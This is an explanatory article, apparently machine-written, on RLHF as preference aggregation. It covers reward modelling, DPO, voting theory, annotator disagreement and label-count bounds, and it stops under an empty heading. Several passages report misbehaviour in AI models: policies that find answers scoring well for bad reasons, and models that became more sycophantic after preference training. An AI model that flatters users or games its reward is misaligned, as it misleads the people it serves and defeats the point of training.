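# Reinforcement learning from human feedback as preference aggregation, and its statistical and computational limits

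## How human comparisons become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. In the standard form, people pick the better of two outputs. A statistical model fitted to many such choices gives each output a numerical score, and the system learns to produce outputs that score well. Developers use the method chiefly on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. People often disagree about which of two answers is better, but the fitted model has to combine their preferences into a single score. This makes it similar to a vote, so voting theory helps explain what can go wrong.

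### Origins

The method in its present form dates from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on tasks that a person can recognize when done well but may be unable to demonstrate or specify. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and said which they preferred, called them equal, or declined to compare them. A typical choice took three to five seconds. The team fitted a reward function to these choices while training the agent on it. People judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach new behaviours such as a backflip.

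Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) dates the first work of this kind on language models to 2019 and treats OpenAI's InstructGPT as the canonical recipe. InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), was a version of the language model GPT-3 tuned on people's comparisons of model outputs. By Lambert's count, the recipe used roughly 10,000 example answers to teach the question-and-answer format, comparisons on 33,000 prompts to fit the reward, and another 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

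### From choices to a reward

A language model, viewed as a *policy*, assigns a probability π(y | x) to each possible answer y to a prompt x. Training on feedback starts from a policy that can already follow instructions, the *reference policy* π_ref. Developers sample two or more answers to the same prompt from this policy or a closely related one, and an annotator picks the better of two. If annotators rank several answers, developers usually split the ranking into pairs.

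To get from choices to scores, the fit needs an assumption about how people choose. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, on which a person prefers y to y′ with probability

σ(η(u(y) − u(y′))), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Here u(y) is the value of answer y to the person, and η, the sharpness, sets how reliably the person picks the better answer. The person almost always picks it when η is large and chooses almost at random when η is near zero. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other.

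Choices alone cannot separate η from u, so the fit looks for one function r(x, y), the *reward model*, that takes the place of their product. It picks the r that makes the observed choices most probable, which amounts to minimizing the loss

L(r) = −Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where y⁺ is the answer the annotator chose, y⁻ the one the annotator rejected, and the sum runs over all comparisons. Suppose that 100 annotators compare answers A and B, and 70 choose A. The loss is then smallest when σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 0.7, that is, when A scores ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 higher than B. Only the difference matters, since adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing.

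When there are many answers, the scores have to fit all the compared pairs jointly, and with real prompts they also have to extend to text that nobody has compared. The reward model is therefore normally a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, that the reward model must generalize to new answers, to new prompts, and from the annotators to the wider population of users.

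### From a reward to a policy

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to earn a high reward. Left to itself, this step tends to find answers that score well for bad reasons, because the reward model is only a proxy and has seen few examples far from the reference policy. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from its starting point. The objective is

maximize over π: E[r(x, y)] − λ·KL(π ‖ π_ref),

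where the expectation is over prompts and over the policy's own answers. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over those same answers, is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate. The weight λ sets the price.

This problem has an exact solution. For a fixed prompt, write Z for the sum of π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/λ) over all answers, and let π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/λ)/Z. A line of algebra turns the objective into λ·log Z − λ·KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π and the second is largest, at zero, when π = π*. So the best policy is

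π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/λ).

The policy π* multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. In the example above, suppose the reference policy gives A and B equal probability. With λ = 1, π* gives A 70% of the time, which matches the annotators' split. With λ = 0.5 it gives A 84% of the time, and with λ = 0.1 more than 99.9%. When optimization is strong, the model therefore almost always gives A, even though 30% of annotators preferred B. Actual training only approximates π*, because there are too many possible answers to enumerate, but most of the theory uses the formula as its benchmark.

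Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same formula backwards. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it as a way to train on preferences with an ordinary classification loss and no reinforcement learning. Solving the formula for the reward gives r(x, y) = λ·log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + λ·log Z(x), a step that *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out. Put this into the Bradley–Terry loss and the Z terms cancel, because both answers belong to the same prompt. What remains is a loss in the policy alone:

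−log σ(λ·log(π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − λ·log(π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x))).

DPO and the two-stage method reach the same π* if they use the same comparisons, the policy is fully flexible and the minimization is perfect. DPO therefore still aggregates preferences, but within the policy rather than in an explicit reward model. In practice, the two methods' results can differ. DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, while reinforcement learning keeps sampling new answers. The DPO paper left open how well DPO policies generalize compared with those trained on an explicit reward. Lambert thinks reinforcement learning has continued to do better despite its greater complexity, though he concedes that the advantage is hard to quantify.

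### Noise or disagreement

Perhaps A is better and the 30 annotators who chose B made a mistake or read carelessly, or perhaps they prefer B and would choose it again.

RLHF has treated errors in human comparisons as noise from early on. When fitting the reward, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people still make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) says that RLHF generally assumes a ground-truth reward, which human preferences reflect with some noise. If that is right, annotators are interchangeable and more labels bring the fitted reward closer to the truth. The assumption is sensible for judging whether a robot has done a backflip, and Halpern and colleagues grant that the approach has worked well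 on tasks where evaluators largely agree.

It is much less sensible for a joke or an answer about abortion, where extra labels measure the split more precisely but don't remove it. The loss function and the fitted gap of 0.85 are the same in both cases, but here the gap favours the larger group's preference instead of estimating quality. An and Du (2026) make the general point in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that a loss function acts as an implicit aggregation rule, whether or not its designers meant to choose one.

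In a 2024 position paper that grew out of a December 2023 workshop in Berkeley, Conitzer and colleagues argued that developers should choose explicitly how to aggregate preferences. They recommended using social choice theory to decide who gives feedback, in what form, and how to combine it. They noted that few researchers had connected the theory to modern AI systems at that time.

### Voting rules and Arrow's theorem

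Social choice theory studies how to combine several people's preferences over a set of alternatives into one decision. A voting rule takes each person's ranking and returns either a winner or a collective ranking. Plurality counts only first places. The Borda count gives an alternative one point for every alternative a voter ranks below it. Instant runoff repeatedly removes the alternative with the fewest first places and transfers those votes to each voter's next remaining choice.

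The choice of rule can decide the result. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three alternatives:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Three voting rules elect different winners from the same ballots, even though no voter has made an error. The Borda count elects C, with 25 points to 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff eliminates C and then elects A by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs discards the narrowest pairwise majority that creates a contradiction and elects B.

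One natural standard is that an alternative should win if a majority prefers it to each of the others in pairwise comparisons. Such an alternative is called a *Condorcet winner*, and one may not exist. Suppose a user asks how much of a common painkiller is safe to take. Answer A gives the figure, B gives the figure with a long list of warnings, and C refers the user to a pharmacist. The annotators fall into three equally large groups. The first wants information and ranks the answers A, B, C. The second wants caution above all and ranks them B, C, A. The third thinks a referral is best but finds the warnings useless, and ranks them C, A, B. Two thirds of the annotators then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No answer is a Condorcet winner, because the majority preferences form a *Condorcet cycle* even though each group's ranking is consistent.

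No set of numerical scores can reproduce a cycle, because r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A) is impossible. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit gives the answers equal scores and predicts an even split in every pair, although the real split is two to one. With equal scores, the formula for π* returns the reference policy, so the feedback has no effect on how often the model gives each of these answers.

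Cycles are one symptom of a wider difficulty that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951. Take at least three alternatives and a finite number of voters, and ask four things of a rule:

- it works for every possible combination of individual rankings;
- the collective preference it returns is complete and transitive, so it compares every pair and contains no cycles;
- if everyone prefers A to B, so does the collective ranking (unanimity);
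- the collective ranking of A and B depends only on how individuals rank A against B (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

Arrow showed that the only rules that meet all four are dictatorships, in which one fixed person's strict preferences always prevail.

A reward model gives every answer a number, so its ranking is complete and transitive, and no single annotator dictates it. It must therefore violate independence or unanimity if it has to handle every combination of rankings. When each answer's score can vary freely and the data are complete, it violates independence, because the fitted model ranks answers as the Borda count does. For example, suppose the 23 voters all moved A to the bottom of their rankings and kept their opinions of B and C. B would then beat C by 36 points to 33, although C was ahead before.

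Conitzer and colleagues draw the usual lesson from Arrow's theorem that a reasonable rule has to relax independence, which leaves many rules to choose from, some much better than others. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, shows that the Borda count satisfies a weaker form of independence, in which the ranking of two alternatives can also depend on how many others each voter places between them. Arrow's conditions also rule out using how strongly people feel. A method that could compare strength of preference across people would escape the theorem, but a choice between two answers does not provide that information.

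### Three kinds of limit

Arrow's theorem would apply even to a developer who knew every annotator's full ranking and had unlimited computing power. Real developers have neither, which can hurt them in three ways that need different remedies.

Some facts about preferences cannot be learned from one kind of data, however much of it is collected. If each annotator judges a single pair once, a 70–30 split could come from 100 people who each choose A with probability 0.7, or from 70 who always choose A and 30 who always choose B. Adding more annotators would not distinguish these two populations, because single judgments do not contain the necessary information. Asking the same people to judge the pair again would show whether their choices vary.

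Comparisons can reveal other facts in principle, but only with many labels. Estimating how people split between two answers to a single prompt, to within two percentage points at 95% confidence, takes about 2,400 independent labels when opinion is nearly even. More data can overcome this kind of *statistical* limit, as can assumptions that let one comparison inform another.

Finally, a developer may have all the data a rule needs and still be unable to compute its result. One attractive rule picks the ranking that contradicts the voters' pairwise preferences as rarely as possible. Checking every ranking is easy for three answers, but twenty answers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible rankings. This limit is computational, and a developer can address it with a better algorithm, an approximation or a different rule.

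A poor result can also occur because the reward model belongs to a class of functions too restricted to represent the patterns in the data. Halpern and colleagues treat these failures separately.

### What human comparisons still do

RLHF is no longer the whole of *post-training*, the training a language model receives after its initial training on text. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert lists it alongside instruction tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. With verifiable rewards, a program checks the result, for instance whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests. Preference training is still used for what no program can check, above all style, tone and the subtler qualities of a good answer.

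Training recipes have grown mostly in their use of reinforcement learning, and Lambert expects that growth to continue. Tülu 3, an open model released by the Allen Institute for AI in 2024, used about a million instruction examples, about a million preference pairs and only about 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, relied mainly on large-scale training on checkable problems and added preference reward models in the final stage. Several 2026 models are built by training separate specialists, each with extensive reinforcement learning, and then distilling them into one system. Kimi K3 uses nine such specialists.

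Collecting preference data from people can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and many teams have a language model make the comparisons instead. Lambert says the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

Preferences still have to be aggregated when a model replaces the human annotators. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic developed for its Claude models, people write a list of principles, the "constitution". A model first revises its own answers using principles drawn from the list. A feedback model then receives a prompt, some of the principles and two answers, and its probability of choosing each answer becomes a training label for the reward model. The rest of the procedure is as described above. But principles conflict, just as people do. When one answer is more helpful but less cautious than the other, the feedback model's choice determines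 how much each consideration counts. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that one might treat the principles themselves as the voters.

A developer who trains on AI feedback still has to decide whose views the principles should express. Halpern and colleagues observe that a constitution is itself produced by aggregating normative principles. The researchers who introduced the method said they chose theirs "in a fairly ad-hoc way", for research purposes, and later experiments have asked members of the public for input.

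## Whose judgements are collected and how much they disagree

If fitting a reward amounts to counting votes, whoever hires the annotators chooses the voters. A different pool might have split 50–50 between answers A and B instead of 70–30, which would have made the fitted reward gap zero instead of 0.85. Millions of people may use the trained model, but only the annotators' choices enter the loss, and an annotator who labels more pairs casts more votes.

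### Annotator pools

InstructGPT was trained on the judgements of about 40 contractors, whom OpenAI hired through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. OpenAI kept those who did well on a screening test of how well they spotted harmful outputs and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different demographic groups. WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that looked up its answers on the web, drew on 56 contractors, but *WebGPT* (2021) reports that five of them supplied about half the data. For an earlier OpenAI project on summarizing text, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports a voluntary survey of labelers. The 21 who answered varied in age, ethnicity and education but were more likely to be White and American.

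Later projects recruited far more widely. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. In Britain and the United States, they recruited samples of 300 people each, matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity, and they ran 33 smaller national studies to balance the other regions. Participants wrote their own prompts and rated answers from up to four models. The sample still skews White, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English.

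Meta's Community Alignment dataset is larger. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes its 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. A data-labelling platform hired them at $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. Subsets totalling 2,215 people are balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. The table compares the dataset with PRISM and with HH, the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Anthropic released in 2022.

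| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per annotator | unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| Labels linked to individual annotators | no | yes | yes |

Companies have also asked the public about principles instead of individual answers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) describes how about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a constitution that Anthropic then used to train a model. *Collective alignment* (2025) compares the views of about 1,000 people around the world with OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave.

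### What a different electorate changes

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues used PRISM to simulate different electorates. They drew random groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 participants, let each group choose the language model it rated highest on average, and then measured how the whole population rated that model. Smaller groups chose worse models more often. The American sample as a whole tended to fare worse when only men chose than when a representative group of the same size chose, and non-White participants fared worse when only White participants chose. Even the most popular model in the American sample had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among four. The groups were picking from 21 finished models, so the experiment does not show how much reward models fitted to their labels would have differed.

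Annotators with different values also need different answers to choose from. Zhang, Milli and colleagues had the polling company YouGov survey 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Participants chose among answers written to express different values, such as a secular or a religious reply to someone who is grieving. Preferences varied widely within every country, but the English answers of 21 language models matched only 41% of people's value profiles. When the researchers sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included one that expressed traditional values, compared with 60% when they told the model to write four answers representing diverse values. Community Alignment therefore uses the second method to generate answers to opening prompts.

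### How often annotators agree

InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and WebGPT's 73%. Researchers on the summarization project agreed with each other on 73% of comparisons, so expertise did not obviously increase agreement.

These rates limit how well any model can predict individual labels. Suppose that on every pair the same share p of annotators sides with the majority. Two random annotators agree if both are in the majority or both are in the minority, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². Setting this to 0.73 gives p ≈ 0.84, so even a perfect predictor of the majority would match only about 84% of the labels.

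The ceiling is highest when all pairs are equally contested. Annotators would also agree 73% of the time if they were unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the other 54%. A perfect predictor would then match 46% + 27% = 73% of labels. Every other mixture gives a ceiling between 73% and the ceiling for equally contested pairs.

InstructGPT's reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of labelers whose data they had trained on, and 69.6% of the choices of labelers left out of training. Depending on how disagreement was spread across pairs, the first figure could be almost at the ceiling set by labeler disagreement or 11 points below it. The small drop between the two figures suggests that the models generalize to new labelers from the same pool, but it is little evidence about other populations. The ceiling applies only when each test label is one person's choice. If the test labels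 are the majority verdicts of a large panel, a model can in principle predict all of them correctly.

Agreement rates also depend on how researchers count ties. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compares a highly educated, specially trained group of annotators with an outside group on 209 pairs. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. On the rest, one group saw a difference and the other called a tie. GPT-4, used as an annotator, agreed with the trained group on 64% of pairs and with the outside group on 44%.

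### Separating carelessness from stable disagreement

Asking the same annotators twice shows how much of the disagreement is stable. Let annotator i choose A over B with probability pᵢ, and let p̄ be the average over annotators. Two different annotators agree with probability p̄² + (1 − p̄)². Annotator i makes the same choice both times with probability pᵢ² + (1 − pᵢ)². Averaged over annotators, self-agreement exceeds agreement between annotators by twice the variance of the pᵢ.

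In the 70–30 example, two people agree 58% of the time. Self-agreement would also be 58% if the split were all noise, and 100% if every annotator had a fixed preference. The calculation assumes that people neither remember their first answer nor change their minds, so researchers need to wait before repeating the question, but not too long.

Such tests are rare and small. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports one in which ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time, but only 17 times out of 29 when they had first called an answer slightly better. If all the comparisons were equally difficult, 68% would mean that a person makes their usual choice about 80% of the time. With so few comparisons, the true rate at which people agree with themselves could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

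People's general views seem steadier. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries after two years and showed them what they had written about how AI should behave. 92% said it still reflected their preferences, although seeing their own words probably encouraged them to agree. Yet when the same people rated and ranked four models in one session, their top-rated model was also their top-ranked one only 68.8% of the time. RLHF mostly collects judgements like these ratings and rankings, not general views.

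Some labels may not express a preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on survey research going back to the 1960s, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly random answers to the same political question months apart, because they had no opinion but answered anyway. Other people weigh real considerations but form their preference on the spot, so a change of wording or order can alter it. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest discarding or downweighting answers with no opinion behind them, while keeping some weight on preferences formed on the spot.

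In an analysis of PRISM and a second dataset, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistent annotators' errors leaned in one direction, so they were not just random noise. But removing these annotators also changes whose judgements count, and the reversals alone don't establish that the new verdicts are better. Repeat questions also miss people who read the task differently. An annotator who takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who takes it to mean emotionally supportive can each be consistent and still disagree, and the remedy for that is a clearer question.

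These checks require the dataset to record who gave each label. Annotator identities also let researchers compare groups. In PRISM, one small Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall, and one small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of these regional differences may reflect chance or subject matter, because the order of the leading models also changed between random samples of 100 people, and participants chose their own topics. Comparisons are more informative when many people judge the same answers, as they do for some prompts in Community Alignment.

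### How reward models score contested pairs

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of disagreement in ordinary preference data. The team obtained the individual labels behind two datasets that had been made public only with combined labels. Four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs of answers in MultiPref, and three to five judged each of about 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2. The team counted a pair as contested if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 were contested. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is complete, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

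Three of the researchers then read 50 contested pairs from each dataset and assigned one or more causes to each:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| How to refuse a request | 20% | 0% |

They concluded that most disagreement comes from differing tastes and readings of the prompt, and that annotator error explains much less. This is plausible for disagreements about length and format, but the causes are the researchers' interpretations, and an annotator who chose the longer answer might have chosen the shorter one a week later. The percentages are also rough, since they are based on 50 pairs per dataset.

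Whatever the cause of the disagreement, the reward models' scores barely reflected it. Models were trained on each dataset and tested on 500 held-out pairs. For one model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's five-point helpfulness scores, the average gap between its scores for the two answers was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner and 1.34 points when some strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other.

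In theory, a Bradley–Terry fit should give contested pairs a smaller gap, as it did in the example of A and B. The team tested this by using a small gap to predict that a pair was contested. A random ranking would place a contested pair above an uncontested one half the time, and the ordinary reward models did so between 40% and 49% of the time. Training on every individual label instead of the majority's choice made the Bradley–Terry model less confident on pairs where annotators agreed (0.67 instead of 0.79 on MultiPref), but its gaps still did not identify the contested pairs. With only a few labels per pair, the model has to infer disagreement from the text, and the usual loss does little to train it to do so.

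Language models used as judges behaved similarly. On MultiPref, a model given a standard judging prompt picked a winner in 74% of pairs where annotators disagreed and 73% of pairs where they agreed.

It is less clear how much users lose when their preferences are pooled. Kirk, Liu and colleagues trained one model on PRISM participants' pooled preferences and another that also adapted to each individual. They showed returning participants answers from both, from the untuned model and from a model prompted with the user's profile. Participants chose the adapted model 31.8% of the time, the pooled one 28.5%, the untuned one 22.0% and the prompted one 17.7%. Most of the improvement came from preferences that people shared. One reason may be length, since each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds of choosing an answer by 1.57. The adapted model may also have had too little data to learn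 individual tastes, since the median PRISM participant had only six conversations.

### Whom to ask

Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that the right pool of annotators depends on their role. They may stand in for the developer and apply its standards to cases it has no time to judge. They may provide evidence about a fact or about what a community believes. Or they may have authority to decide how the system behaves because they represent the people it affects.

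Contractors are well suited to standing in for a developer, because the developer can train them, answer their questions, check their work against its own labels and overrule them when they disagree with it. Experts are suited to factual questions, because other annotators may miss a subtle error in a proof or a drug dose.

Users have one advantage over both, since they know what they meant. InstructGPT's labelers had to guess the intention behind other people's prompts. But users who volunteer feedback are not a random sample. GPT models did much worse in PRISM than on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote on answers, though PRISM's more controversial topics may explain part of the difference.

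The best argument for a representative sample is that it gives people a say in a system that affects them. Coyne thinks that a lone annotator has no authority, but that a randomly chosen, representative group could have some if the developer agrees to be bound by its choices. Even with such a group, people who never label anything may have views on where labels come from and which ones to use, as *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) points out.

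The choice of pool also determines what 73% agreement means. If annotators are supposed to apply a company's policy, this level of agreement suggests that the policy is unclear or that some of them are careless. But a representative sample of a divided public should disagree, and a developer who removes annotators for disagreeing with the rest would lose the information the sample was meant to provide. Coyne therefore recommends splitting annotation into separate questions, each with its own pool. For instance, experts could judge whether an answer is accurate, while a representative sample judges how a model should discuss abortion.

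### Whether preferences are the right thing to aggregate

A better sample of raters doesn't help if the raters prefer answers that are bad for them. In PRISM-X, training on participants' preferences made models more sycophantic (by 0.5 points on a ten-point scale) and more inclined to act like a friend (by 0.6 points). Participants rated answers with either trait more highly, even after the researchers controlled for length. PRISM had already warned that people's preferences can conflict with their own interests or with other people's.

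Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences are a poor summary of what people value. People construct preferences from values and reasons that a ranking leaves out. Some values may also be incommensurable, so that a person has no fixed rate for trading one against another and no single utility function describes what that person values. They think developers should align an AI system with standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant. They want everyone with a stake in the system to negotiate those standards, which, like a doctor's duties, would not come from averaging what people happen to want.

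Asking annotators to judge answers against a standard seems to move the aggregation problem without removing it. People will disagree about what a good assistant should do, and someone has to combine their views into one standard. They will also disagree about which of two answers meets it better, and a developer who fits a reward to those judgements uses the same loss as for personal preferences. Voting theory therefore still seems to apply. But the standard does change what annotators vote on. They are asked which answer a conscientious assistant would give instead of which they prefer, and a rule against flattery can exclude an answer that most people would have chosen.

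The reply is weaker against the point about incommensurable values. An annotator who cannot weigh honesty against kindness in a particular case has no preference to report, yet a forced choice will record one. Christiano and colleagues let their contractors decline to compare two clips, and a developer who offered the same option could count how often annotators are unable to compare two responses.

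## How many comparisons are needed

Measuring opinion on one pair of answers takes thousands of labels, but a reward model can learn from one label per prompt, as long as what it learns on one prompt also holds on others.

### One pair of answers

Suppose that 52% of a population prefers answer A to answer B. If n randomly chosen people each judge the pair once, the share choosing A has a standard error of about 0.5/√n. A test at the 5% significance level detects a preference when this share is more than 1.96 standard errors from one half. For the test to succeed 80% of the time, the true share must lie another 0.84 standard errors further out. Two percentage points must therefore equal 2.8 standard errors:

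0.02 = 2.8 × 0.5/√n, which gives n ≈ 4,900.

That is twice the 2,400 labels needed to estimate the split to within two points. With 2,400 labels, the true share equals the test's threshold, so the test fails to detect the preference half the time. Detecting a larger majority takes far fewer labels, about 780 for a 55% majority and fewer than 50 for a 70% majority.

Asking the same question separately in each of 100 groups takes 490,000 labels for this one pair, about twice as many as the whole Community Alignment dataset contains. Even then, if every group were evenly split, about five of the 100 tests would show a preference by chance. Keeping the risk of any false result below 5% takes about 11,700 labels per group, or 1.17 million in all.

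All these figures assume independent judgements. When a developer averages over many prompts, as when estimating a model's overall win rate, labels from the same annotator tend to be correlated. If each annotator gives m labels with pairwise correlation ρ, n labels in total are equivalent to n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. Community Alignment has about 65 comparisons per annotator. If ρ were only 0.05, its 233,319 comparisons would be equivalent to about 56,000 independent ones.

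### What a shared reward model saves

If every prompt were a separate problem, detecting a 52% majority on one pair of responses for each of InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts would take about 160 million labels. HH and PRISM have one annotator per prompt. One annotator can be enough because a reward model uses the same parameters for every prompt. If people value a direct first sentence about equally in answers on cooking and on tax, labels on both topics help estimate the same weight.

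In the simplest version, the reward is r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y), where φ turns a prompt and an answer into d numerical features and θ holds their weights. All n comparisons then help estimate the same d weights. If n is much larger than d and most pairs are close to evenly split, standard large-sample theory gives a mean squared error of about 4d/n for the fitted reward gaps, averaged over the compared pairs. With 1,000 features, matching the precision of the 52% test takes 4.9 million labels, or about 150 per prompt instead of 4,900. Reducing the typical error to 0.2, which is still enough to turn a predicted 50–50 split into 55–45, takes 100,000 labels, or three per prompt.

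Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a bound of the same form. They assume that every label follows the Bradley–Terry model with the same true weights θ*, that the features are known and fixed, and that the lengths of the feature and weight vectors are at most L and B. If the compared pairs also differ in every direction of the feature space, then with probability at least 1 − δ

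‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ C·√((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n)), where γ = 1/(2 + e^(LB) + e^(−LB)).

The matrix Σ averages the products (φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′))(φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′))ᵀ over the compared pairs, so the left side is the root-mean-square error of the fitted reward gaps on those pairs. Halving the error takes four times as many labels, and doubling the number of features takes about twice as many to keep the same error. The theorem gives no value for C, so it can't be used to calculate the actual number of labels needed.

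It is also unclear what d should be for a reward model with billions of trainable parameters. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a bound for models trained on several tasks at once that does not use the parameter count. The bound on the gap between training and test error depends instead on how many bits it takes to encode all the fitted models together, and shared structure reduces that number. It is therefore plausible that a large reward model can learn from few labels, but a developer still has to measure how many.

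A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, but they all come from one person, so they provide less information than six independent comparisons would. Zhu and colleagues show that splitting rankings into pairs, as InstructGPT did, still converges to the right weights. Fitting the whole ranking at once is more precise when the sample is large.

### Lopsided comparisons and active choice

The factor γ is the slope of the logistic curve at the edge of the permitted reward range, and it shrinks exponentially as the range grows. For LB = 1, 1/γ² is about 26. For LB = 5, it is about 22,600, so the bound requires almost 900 times as many labels. Part of this increase may come from the proof, since the large-sample formula contains 1/γ instead of 1/γ², but 1/γ also grows exponentially with the range.

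This happens because lopsided votes provide little information about the size of the reward gap. If 99% of people prefer A, the gap is 4.6, and if 99.5% do, it is 5.3, but 100 labels would rarely be enough to distinguish the two cases. A label on a pair with a 99-to-1 split provides about one twenty-fifth as much information about the gap as a label on an evenly split pair.

Comparing two good answers with each other can take far fewer labels than comparing each with a poor one. Suppose the good answers have rewards of 5 and 7 and the poor one has a reward of 0. The good answers beat the poor one 99.3% and 99.9% of the time, and telling those rates apart takes more than 3,000 labels. When the good answers are compared directly, the better one wins 88% of the time, so about a dozen labels are enough to identify it.

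Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, turn this idea into an algorithm. In each round the policy in training supplies one answer and a fixed opponent supplies the other. A bonus in the training objective favours policies that might beat the opponent. The policy from each round becomes the opponent in the next, so the opponent improves step by step. For rewards that span a range R, the algorithm comes within ε of the best expected reward after a number of comparisons of order

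d·R⁷·log|𝓡|/ε²,

ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof assumes Bradley–Terry labels, a finite set 𝓡 of candidate rewards that includes the true one, and win probabilities that are linear in d known features. It also needs a KL penalty that becomes very small and a best policy at a bounded KL divergence from the reference policy.

This settles an open question, because earlier bounds for such algorithms all grew exponentially with R. But R⁷ is larger than e^R until R reaches about 21, where the better answer would be favoured by more than a billion to one. For realistic values of R, the theorem alone therefore doesn't show that the method needs fewer comparisons. In the paper's experiments, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way beat the comparison model on 73.3% of held-out prompts, against 72.4% with repeated rounds of DPO. A reward model made all the judgements in that test,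 so the result is weak evidence about how many fewer human labels the method would need.

Developers also need fewer labels if they skip comparisons whose results they can already predict. The algorithm in Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, keeps every reward function that fits the labels so far and asks a person only when these functions disagree about a new output. The number of human labels then depends on how complex the reward is, not on how many outputs reinforcement learning generates. The bound on this number still contains the inverse square of the logistic curve's smallest slope, so the exponential factor remains. Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing answers whose features differ in ways that past pairs have covered poorly. Together with the point about opponents, this implies that the most useful pairs are close in overall value but different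 in content, so comparing two paraphrases teaches the model almost nothing.

### Why the policy guarantee depends on coverage

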